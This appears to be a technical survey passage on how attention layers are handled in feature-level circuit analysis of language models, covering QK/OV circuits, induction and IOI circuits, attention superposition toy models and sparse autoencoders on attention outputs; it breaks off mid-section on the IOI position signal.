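# Attention layers in feature-level circuit analysis before frozen attention patterns became standard

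## How an attention layer works and what a feature circuit needs from it

Feature-level circuit analysis is a way of explaining why a language model produced a particular output. Researchers break the model's internal activations down into *features*, directions in activation space that are active on few inputs and that a person can often describe in words (for example, a Polish surname or text inside square brackets). They then trace which features activated which others between the prompt and the prediction. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, and most of it studies the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models.

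A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position in the text separately, and attention layers move information between positions. During 2023 and 2024, researchers found workable ways to trace features through MLP layers, but attention layers were harder to trace through. Attention layers are made up of heads, which select positions and copy information from them, and the tools that explained the copying explained little about the selection. Several methods from 2024 took the selection as given, and this became the default in 2025.

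### One head, step by step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. From then on, each position carries a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have written. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, which give the model's prediction of the next token.

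An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each independently adds its output to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used for experiments in this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Suppose one head is computing its output for position $i$, the destination, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$.

1. Multiplying $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ gives a *query* for the destination. Multiplying $x_j$ by another matrix, $W_K$, gives a *key* for every position up to and including $i$. Queries and keys are short vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long, while the stream has hundreds or thousands.
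2. The dot product of the query with a key is the *attention score* $s_{ij}$ for that pair of positions. (Most implementations also divide it by a constant.)
3. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$. The results are positive and sum to one. They are the *attention pattern*, and they give the share that the destination takes from each position.
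4. Multiplying $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ gives a *value* for each position. The head adds the values up, weighted by the pattern.
5. A last matrix, $W_O$, maps this sum back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

Some papers also use "score" for the pattern weight, which is the value after the softmax. A score before the softmax depends only on the two positions in the pair, while a pattern weight depends on the scores of every position the head could have attended to.

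Before a layer reads from the stream, the model rescales the vector, which is called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues folded most of this operation into the neighbouring weight matrices and treated the rest as a scaling factor that varies from input to input. Circuit analysis generally makes some simplification like this.

### Where to look and what to move

The five steps collapse into two formulas. Substituting each into the next gives the head's output at position $i$ as

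$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

with a pattern that comes from the scores

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j .$$

The four matrices now appear only in pairs, and Elhage and colleagues built their framework on this observation. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ defines the *query-key (QK) circuit*, which computes the scores that determine where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ defines the *output-value (OV) circuit*, which determines what the head copies from an attended position and how it writes that information at the destination. The OV circuit is linear, so doubling the source vector doubles its contribution if the attention pattern is held fixed. The QK circuit is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either the source or the destination vector when the other is fixed. The softmax applied to the scores is nonlinear.

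The separation between the QK and OV circuits causes errors in small models. In a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs, a head acts on triples of tokens: a source earlier in the text, the present token, and the next token. The QK circuit links the source to the present token and the OV circuit links the source to the next token, but neither links all three. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found these errors when they read through the expanded weights of such models.

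A small forward pass makes the division of labour concrete. Let a head have two source positions, a left one with score 2 and a right one with score 0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the softmax gives the left position a weight of 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and the right position 0.12. Now take some feature in a later layer that reads from the stream at the destination. If the head attended entirely to the left position, its OV circuit would contribute 3 to that feature; if it attended entirely to the right position, it would contribute 1. The feature then receives

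$$0.88 \times 3 + 0.12 \times 1 = 2.76 .$$

Each term is a pattern weight times an OV term. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses the same product to measure how much a source position contributes through a head. The product doesn't show that this contribution also depends on the scores of other positions. If the right position's score rises from 0 to 2 and everything else stays the same, both weights become 0.5 and the feature receives 2. The left position's contribution falls from 2.64 to 1.5, although its content and its own score haven't changed.

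### Two tasks: induction and indirect object identification

Researchers have tested ideas about attention on the same few behaviours again and again, and two of them matter most here.

*Induction* is the completion of a repeated sequence. If the text contains A B and later A again, the model predicts B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction favours "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by two properties, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of the language doesn't help. The head attends back to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

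A single head cannot do this, because the token B itself contains no information about the A before it. The usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from each position to the one before, so at B it writes information about A into the residual stream. At the second A, the induction head's query for A best matches the key at B, and the head copies B through its OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues called this K-composition, since the output of one head goes into the keys of another. Heads can also feed the queries of later heads (Q-composition) or their values (V-composition). Two heads that compose through values behave like a single head with a combined pattern and a combined OV matrix. Composition through queries or keys changes where the later head attends and cannot be reduced this way. Induction depends on such composition, so an account that records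 only that the prediction "sat" came from the earlier "sat" omits how the head came to attend there.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, that some heads copy whole lexical units by attending to the ends of multi-token words, in parallel with the heads that copy token by token. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Feature-circuit research has mostly stayed with the simple A B … A pattern, which is easy to generate and score.

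The other standard test is *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task for GPT-2 small and labelled the positions that matter. S1 and S2 are the two occurrences of the subject (John), and IO is the indirect object (Mary). A simple algorithm solves the task by finding all the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Across 100,000 generated examples, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. That figure compares only the two names, and the model's average probability for the indirect object was 49%. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines sparse features on IOI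 prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model.

IOI is a good test for attention because the last step of the model's algorithm depends on where heads attend. Wang and colleagues found heads at the final position that copy whichever name they attend to. Heads in earlier layers write into the *queries* of these copying heads and turn their attention away from John. The OV circuit of a copying head would output "John" as readily as "Mary", so almost everything specific to the task lies in which position the head attends to.

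### Features, dictionaries and what they miss

Wang and colleagues built their explanation out of whole heads, whereas feature-level analysis uses smaller parts. Individual neurons are smaller than heads, but they are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*.

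The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use superposition when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. One toy model had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but the interference is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

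The demonstration used toy networks, and the paper that presented it said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Some features may also not be single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent findings of interpretable features with a more complicated geometry. Still, treating sparse features as directions has been productive enough that nearly all feature-circuit work does so.

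If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, a suitable algorithm might recover the stock. The standard tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few features. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes how active each feature is,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as

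$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and the directions together make up the *dictionary*. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero. L0, the average number of features active at one position, measures how sparse the activations are. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, though they trained others with as many as 131,072.

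The reconstruction is never perfect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote each activation as $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$, where the *error term* $\epsilon(x)$ is the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, the error accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance. Even so, when they removed the residual stream's error terms from their circuits, performance on the task fell well below its former maximum. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP layers reduced performance less.

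An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network and is silent on how a layer turned its input into its output. For an MLP layer that is a real gap. A feature on the output side is typically a mixture of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the influence of an input feature on an output feature changes from prompt to prompt. A *transcoder* gets around this. It is a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input, so that it can stand in for the layer. The architecture is that of an SAE; only the training target differs. Once transcoders have replaced the MLPs, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is the product of two factors:

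$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \;\times\; (\text{its decoder direction} \cdot \text{the later feature's encoder direction}).$$

The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder features about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. However, transcoders for MLP layers don't address attention, because they read and write at a single position.

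### What would close a circuit

A *circuit*, in general, is a part of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. It is a graph, and what its nodes and edges stand for depends on the method. In a feature circuit the nodes are features active at particular token positions, usually together with the error terms. The edges carry attributions, numbers for how much an earlier node contributed to a later one. Marks and colleagues estimated these numbers with gradients, asking how a quantity of interest (for instance, the difference in log probability between "are" and "is") would change if a node's activation changed. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used transcoders to avoid the approximation. In their graph the activation $a_u$ of every node with inputs follows exactly from the nodes that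 feed it,

$$a_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{v} k_{v,u}\, a_v\Big),$$

where $k_{v,u}$ is the weight of the edge from $v$ to $u$. Tracing backwards, every path ends in a leaf. Some leaves are features of the input tokens or their positions, and these one can interpret. Others are error terms, which have no inputs in the graph and no known meaning.

In a *closed circuit*, earlier features account for every activation and every edge weight, all the way back to the input tokens. Error terms are one obstacle to this, though better dictionaries should shrink them. Attention would remain an obstacle even with a perfect dictionary.

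An edge that connects two features at the same position and bypasses attention has a constant weight, which can be computed from the model and the transcoders. An edge from position $j$ to position $i$ through a head has a weight equal to the pattern weight $A_{ij}$ times an OV term. In the forward pass above, the left position contributed 0.88 × 3. The 3 splits cleanly into contributions from the features active at that position. The 0.88 depends on how features at the source and the destination interacted through the QK circuit, and on the scores of all other positions, which entered through the softmax. None of that appears among the inputs to the edge. A researcher can expand the scores into contributions from pairs of features, but these no longer fit on a graph whose edges join one feature to one other. The alternative is to freeze the pattern, treating it as a constant taken from the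 forward pass. Ge and colleagues' graph is linear under this condition. The edge is still exact when the pattern is frozen, but the graph does not explain the pattern weight. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, report that on many prompts the crux of the computation is which heads carried an edge and why they attended where they did. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, still count the reason for each head's attention as a crucial part of finding a circuit. On the IOI prompt, a graph with frozen patterns can show "Mary" features at the name feeding the prediction "Mary" at the end, but it does not show why the heads did not attend to John.

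## Why single attention heads stopped serving as the unit of analysis, 2021 to 2023

The first circuits researchers drew for transformer language models had whole attention heads as nodes. Heads were a natural choice because they run independently, so a researcher can switch one off and leave the rest of the layer running, and because their attention patterns are easy to plot and read. Elhage and colleagues' 2021 account of induction described a circuit of this kind. Wang and colleagues took the approach much further with their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), but acknowledged that its nodes were coarser than the features used in an earlier definition of circuits.

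### The IOI circuit, head by head

"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the logits with a technique it called *path patching*. The technique needs two runs of the model, one on an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt and one on the same sentence with three unrelated names. The researcher then inserts one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the logits or the route into the queries of certain later heads. If the logit difference between the two names in the IOI prompt drops sharply, that route matters for the task.

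The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. On "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the main steps are these:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and write that the name has occurred before. *Induction heads*, working with *previous-token heads*, arrive at the same information by attending to the token after the first "John".
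2. At the final position, four *S-inhibition heads* attend to the second "John" and pass what they find there into the queries of the copying heads.
3. The copying heads, three *name-mover heads*, attend to "Mary" and output the name.

To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of various names through each head's OV matrix and computed the resulting logits. For the name movers, the input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Another class of heads, the *negative* name movers, attends to names in the same way but lowers their logits.

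The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from John by passing on the name itself (a token signal) or something about where it first stood (a position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two with altered prompts, for instance with new names in the old places, or with the first mentions of the two names swapped. They transplanted the S-inhibition outputs from these runs into the original run, and the results came close to

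$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}} .$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ uses the same values for the identity signal, plus 0 for a random name. Position therefore had more than twice the effect of identity.

Wang and colleagues (2022) could not say what the position signal consisted of. Adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56), which ruled out absolute position, and they guessed that the signal encoded the distance between the two mentions of John. They had identified the heads that carried the signal but had not broken down the vectors those heads wrote. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) later did so and showed that the guess was wrong. The signal encoded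 whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

The head-level circuit summarised the behaviour well. It kept 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside it was replaced by average activations. The mechanism depends on detecting the duplicated name, which suggested that an extra sentence repeating "Mary" would confuse the model. With such a sentence, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

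When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They called eight of these heads *backup name movers*. A head's importance, as measured by removing it, therefore depends on which other heads remain. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model most differently, and found gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads also remained unexplained.

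### One head, two roles

The names of the classes suggest that each head has one role. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes a head with two roles in the same circuit. The model has no MLP layers and was trained on English and Python. A docstring is the description under a function's first line, and it commonly lists the function's arguments in order, each after the word "param". If the function takes arguments A, B and C and the docstring has already listed A and B, the model should predict C.

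The model outputs C by bringing information about B to two places. In the function's first line, head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) copies B onto the comma that follows it, and a head in the next layer copies it from the comma onto C. In the docstring, head 1.4 attends from the latest "param" to the B after the previous "param", and copies B to the end of the prompt. Two heads in the last layer match the information about B in these two places, attend to C, and output it. So head 1.4 acts as a previous-token head at the comma and an induction head at "param".

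Short artificial prompts confirmed this. Each had three ordinary words between two copies of the same token. From the last position, an induction head should attend to the first of the three words and a previous-token head to the third. When the repeated token was "param", head 1.4 showed the induction pattern. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, so it was probably inactive. The current token alone didn't determine the pattern either, because replacing the third word with an equals sign produced induction in the comma case.

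The docstring circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance, so it is an incomplete account of the task, but head 1.4's double role doesn't depend on the missing half. One can still draw the circuit by giving the head two nodes, one at each position. Wang and colleagues also defined nodes as pairs of a head and a position. This works for a single prompt format, but it means giving up the hope that a label learned on one task will hold on the next, which leaves a catalogue of heads with little value. The problem doesn't seem limited to tiny models, since Kissane and colleagues later estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles.

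### More behaviours than heads

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed the hypothesis of *attention superposition*. It holds that a layer can have more attentional behaviours than heads by spreading each behaviour over several heads, much as a layer can hold more features than neurons. The hypothesis also cast doubt on whether each role belongs to one head, a condition under which even a head with several roles would still be a usable unit.

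This hypothesis is hard to test in a real language model because nobody has a list of the model's true behaviours. A head that researchers can't interpret may have several roles, or it may perform one part of a computation spread over many heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) still gives the difficulty of telling these cases apart as a reason to study simpler settings. The 2023 work on the hypothesis used toy models, in which the researchers chose the behaviours themselves.

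Jermyn, Olah and Henighan used skip-trigrams, rules such as "if 0 occurred earlier and the present token is 1, predict 4". All the rules shared the same earlier token, so another might be "if 0 occurred earlier and the present token is 2, predict 5". As with "keep … in bay", a single head that attends to the 0 raises the scores for 4 and 5 alike, whichever token is present. When they trained one-layer models on more of these rules than there were heads, each rule ended up in at least two heads.

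They did not yet know what algorithm the models had learned. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked it out for a two-head model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), and found that two heads are enough for a large number of such rules, with no errors:

- The first head always attends to the present token and raises the completion that goes with it, 4 for a 1 and 5 for a 2.
- The second head attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the present token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output.

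Suppose the first head adds 6 to the logit of token 4. If the text contains a 0, the second head adds nothing and the 6 stands. If it doesn't, the second head adds −6, the two cancel, and all tokens come out equally likely, which is the right answer for random text. Examined alone, the first head would seem to predict 4 after every 1. The condition that a 0 must have occurred lies wholly in where the *other* head attends. (Trained models were less tidy and divided the rules between the heads, so that each head handled a subset.)

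The solution also weakened the case for superposition because it showed that the task could be divided into two jobs for two heads. The researchers said they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of it.

Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, looked for a case where the sharing would be more genuine. In their task, the heads attend from a final token that is always 0. Exactly two earlier tokens are "signals" from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, and the answer depends on this pair. Each of the ten possible unordered pairs has its own arbitrary completion. A model with one attention layer and two heads solved the task perfectly.

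Each head learned a strict ranking of the signals and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. The two rankings were generally reversed, so that between them the heads covered both signals. A head that attends to a 3 raises the completions of pairs containing 3, but it can leave out some of them. If it ranks 2 above 3 and is nonetheless attending to a 3, there can be no 2 in the text, so it need not raise the completion for the pair (2, 3). For a sequence with a 3 and a 4, this gives:

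| Head | Ranking | Attends to | Raises the completions for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 4) |
| Second | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | (2, 4), (3, 4), (4, 4) |

Only (3, 4) gets support from both heads, so it scores highest. Neither head determines the answer alone, and each head's output can be interpreted only in terms of that head's own ranking. The OV circuit uses information about tokens the head did *not* attend to, which complicates any analysis that studies copying separately from selection.

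Greenspan and Wynroe also pointed out that a single head can solve the task if its value vectors have at least four dimensions. The head could attend equally to both signals, and each signal could raise the score of every pair containing it, with a little extra for doubles, so that the correct pair would score highest. The heads in the model above had five dimensions, so each had enough to solve the task alone, but training led them to share it.

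The toy model closest to the original idea of superposition came in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Jermyn, Olah and Conerly began with five "true" behaviours, each with its own random attention pattern and its own OV matrix, and trained a model to squeeze them into two heads. Each behaviour $f$ gets a pair of numbers $m_f$, its share in each head, and the same shares mix both the patterns and the OV matrices. Multiplying this out gives the two heads' combined output at position $i$:

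$$\sum_{f,g} (m_f \cdot m_g) \sum_j A^{f}_{ij}\, W^{g}_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The terms with $f = g$ are the intended behaviours. In the others, one behaviour's pattern moves information through another behaviour's OV matrix. These crossed terms would vanish if all the $m_f$ were orthogonal, but five orthogonal vectors cannot fit in a plane. After training, the geometry of the five vectors strongly resembled that of features in toy models of neurons. This happened when the OV matrices were sparse and tended not to when they were dense, presumably because the input to a crossed term usually contains nothing that a sparse matrix acts on.

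In this model the attention patterns are given as inputs rather than computed from queries and keys, and the mixed patterns don't have to be positive or sum to one, as a softmax would require. The model shows that the OV side of attention can store behaviours in superposition, but leaves open whether a real QK circuit could produce the matching patterns. Evidence from a trained language model came only in 2025, when Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found in *Progress on Attention* that tying each learned attention feature to a single head made the results clearly worse.

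### Features without attention

By autumn 2023, sparse autoencoders offered a unit of analysis smaller than the attention head, but the first papers applied them to other parts of the model. Bricken and colleagues decomposed MLP activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, had mixed success on MLPs, and left attention heads to future work.

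Researchers tested their features on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They ran the model on a sentence with a different indirect object, copied selected feature activations from that run into the original one, and measured how close the output came to that of the other sentence. They needed fewer features than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to get equally close. This located the relevant information in the residual stream at a given layer, but it didn't show how the information got there.

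Cunningham and colleagues' small circuit for a feature that predicts closing parentheses has the same limitation. They switched off features in one layer's residual stream and recorded which features in the next layer weakened. An edge found this way combines the effects of the attention and MLP between those two points, so it doesn't show which head was involved or why it attended where it did.

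Adding each attention head as a single node would not have fixed a feature graph that left heads out. Every feature that passed through head 1.4 would share one node, whether the head was doing induction or copying the previous token, so the graph would show paths between features that never interact. If a behaviour was spread over two heads, neither node would represent it. To trace features through an attention layer, researchers first had to decompose its heads' outputs.

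## Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, 2024

In January 2024, Kissane and colleagues began training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on attention outputs, which the first feature dictionaries had mostly left out. They started with the last attention layer of a two-layer model, then covered all twelve layers of GPT-2 small and, by June, one layer of Google's Gemma-2B. Most of the features they found were interpretable, and they used them to settle an open question about indirect object identification (IOI). But in some layers, the dictionaries lost too much information for the researchers to rebuild the IOI circuit from features.

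### One dictionary for all the heads of a layer

One could train an SAE at several places in an attention layer. Let $z_k$ be the weighted sum of values that head $k$ computes at a position, before the matrix $W_O$ maps it to the size of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each $z_k$ has 64 numbers. One could train a separate SAE on each head's $z_k$, but these SAEs would miss features that several heads write together, and the attention superposition hypothesis predicts that such features exist. An SAE trained on the layer's final output would catch shared features, but it wouldn't show what each head contributed, because the layer has already added the heads' outputs together.

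Kissane and colleagues instead joined the twelve $z_k$ vectors end to end and trained one SAE per layer on the resulting 768 numbers. The layer's final output is a linear function of this long vector, so they expected to find the same features in either place. The advantage is that each feature's decoder vector $d_f$ now divides into twelve slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature, and dividing by the total gives the head's share:

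$$h_{f,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{f,k} \rVert}{\sum_m \lVert d_{f,m} \rVert} .$$

Suppose a layer has three heads with two dimensions each, and a feature's decoder vector is proportional to (3, 4, 0, 3, 2, 0). The slices are (3, 4), (0, 3) and (2, 0), with lengths 5, 3 and 2, so the heads' shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Real features range from concentrated in a few heads to spread across many. One feature in layer 2 of GPT-2 small is active on tokens that follow the name "Dave". Its largest share is only 0.18, and three other heads have shares between 0.11 and 0.17.

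The share is a proxy that ignores $W_O$, which may enlarge one head's slice more than another's. It is also the same for every prompt, although the heads that activate a feature can vary. To see which heads activated a feature on a given prompt, Kissane and colleagues used direct feature attribution, which splits the feature's activation into a sum over heads or source positions. In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team tried attention output SAEs and listed the lack of a fixed assignment of features to heads as one of the SAEs' drawbacks.

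Some features may also extend beyond one layer. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE jointly on the value vectors from two layers of an 18-layer model, and compared it with a pair of SAEs trained on the same layers separately. At equal reconstruction error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features. They took this as significant evidence that attention features can span layers, in which case an SAE trained on a single layer captures only part of each such feature.

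### Sparsity, fidelity and interpretability

To measure how much of a layer's function an SAE preserves, researchers replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction during the forward pass ("splicing in" the SAE) and see how much worse the model predicts text. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the SAE spliced in, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the layer's output set to zero, then

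$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L} .$$

For example, if the normal loss is 3.0, setting the output to zero raises it to 3.5, and the SAE raises it to 3.1, the SAE recovers 80%. Kissane and colleagues aimed for roughly that figure with about 20 active features, in line with the earlier MLP dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which recovered 79%. Their results were:

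| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| Layer 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| Layer 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% |
| Layer 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% |
| Layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| Layer 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| Layer 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% |
| Layer 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% |
| Layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| Layer 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% |
| Layer 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% |
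| Layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Two-layer model, layer 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The last column is based on 30 random features per layer. Two of the paper's authors looked at each feature's strongest examples and some weaker ones, and accepted the feature only if they saw a clear pattern throughout. With samples this small, most differences between layers could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 41% to 77% for layer 8 and from 83% to almost 100% for layer 4, so that gap is probably real. The sample also excluded *dead* features, which are almost never active, so the percentages don't reflect how much of each dictionary was dead.

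Loss recovered has weaknesses too. It compares an SAE with setting the layer's whole output to zero, a baseline so drastic that an SAE can score well while still losing something important. Kissane and colleagues also warned against comparing the percentages between different places in a model. Zeroing the residual stream does far more damage than zeroing one attention layer, so an SAE on the stream tends to get a higher percentage even if it hurts the model more.

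The evidence for larger models was limited. Gemma-2B had only one SAE, trained with a different loss function. It used 90 active features per position and still recovered less of the loss than any of the GPT-2 small SAEs.

### Three families of features

Kissane and colleagues found three kinds of feature in every model. *Induction features* predict a particular token because it followed the current token earlier. *Local context features* are active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question. *High-level context features* stay active through most of a text on some subject. They studied one of each in the two-layer model.

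The induction feature predicts "board". It activates when a token that earlier came just before "board" appears again, such as a second "black" after "blackboard". To check whether it was a general feature for expecting "board", the researchers tried a sentence about a student running fingernails down a chalk…, where "board" is the obvious continuation. The feature stayed inactive until they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. One induction head, 1.6, accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation, and when the feature was strongly active, more than 99.9% of the variance came from earlier "board" tokens.

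Head shares helped in the search for more features like this one. Head 1.6 had a share of at least 0.6 in 586 features, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for induction behaviour. Only 3 of 500 features in which that head had a low share passed. The induction features made up about 5% of the live dictionary, and each was specific to one predicted token. Adding a feature for each token is a worrying way for a dictionary to grow, because the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of features in the whole dictionary, and a larger model might have many such families of features.

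The local context feature is active in questions that begin with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. Three heads each contributed more than 10% of its variance, mostly by moving information from the word "Which". Because the SAE covered the whole layer, it could represent their joint output as one feature. This is consistent with attention superposition but doesn't establish it, since the three heads may attend to "Which" for different reasons. The high-level context feature, for text about pets, has a simpler explanation, because a single head can attend to earlier words like "dog" or "canine" and copy information from them.

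GPT-2 small had other feature families, many of which matched heads that researchers already knew. Features that predict the next item in a sequence (17 after 15 and 16) relied heavily on head 9.1, a known successor head. Features that predict a name from earlier in the text came mainly from heads 9.9 and 9.6, two of the name movers in the IOI circuit. A feature that completes phrases like "two and a half" was more surprising, because it seems to require checking two conditions at once (the current word is "a" or "and", and a number came before), which one would expect an MLP layer to do.

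### Inspecting all 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues also used the head shares as a quick way to study the heads themselves. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they took the ten features in which the head had the largest share, and an annotator judged whether the features had something in common. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another 8 heads had one or two exceptions, 4 had features of exactly two kinds, and the remaining 118 were more mixed. The estimate that about 90% of the heads have several roles comes from these counts.

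The estimate depends on how strictly a single role is defined. It falls to 85% if the 8 heads with minor exceptions count as having one role. The annotator assigned several roles to head 5.10 because its ten features track unrelated contexts, but tracking context could reasonably count as a single role. The estimate may also be too low, because a head that seems to have one role based on ten features may have others further down the list. A finding of several roles is therefore stronger evidence than a finding of one.

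They checked one case without using the SAE. The top features of head 10.2 suggested that it does two seemingly unrelated tasks, copying digits from earlier in the text and completing web addresses. On artificial prompts for each task, removing head 10.2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in its layer.

Comparing the top features of two heads also helped with the older question of why models have so many induction heads when one would seem to be enough. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The features of head 5.1 were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage (A B C … A B, predicting C), while those of head 5.5 needed only one matching token.

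Kissane and colleagues then tested this directly on the attention patterns. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's average attention weight on the token that induction predicts was below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5.5's was already about 0.7 with a single match. They then took real text with longer matches and replaced the first A, so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's weight on C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43, so the two heads aren't simply duplicates. Kissane and colleagues had drawn this hypothesis from the features and confirmed it with the attention patterns, but they did not explain how the query-key (QK) circuit of head 5.1 checks for the longer match.

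### The word "and" in the IOI circuit

In the IOI circuit, the induction heads write a position signal at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads pass it on. The open question was what this signal consists of. Head-level analysis could reveal little more, because an induction head's attention pattern looks much the same wherever the name first appeared.

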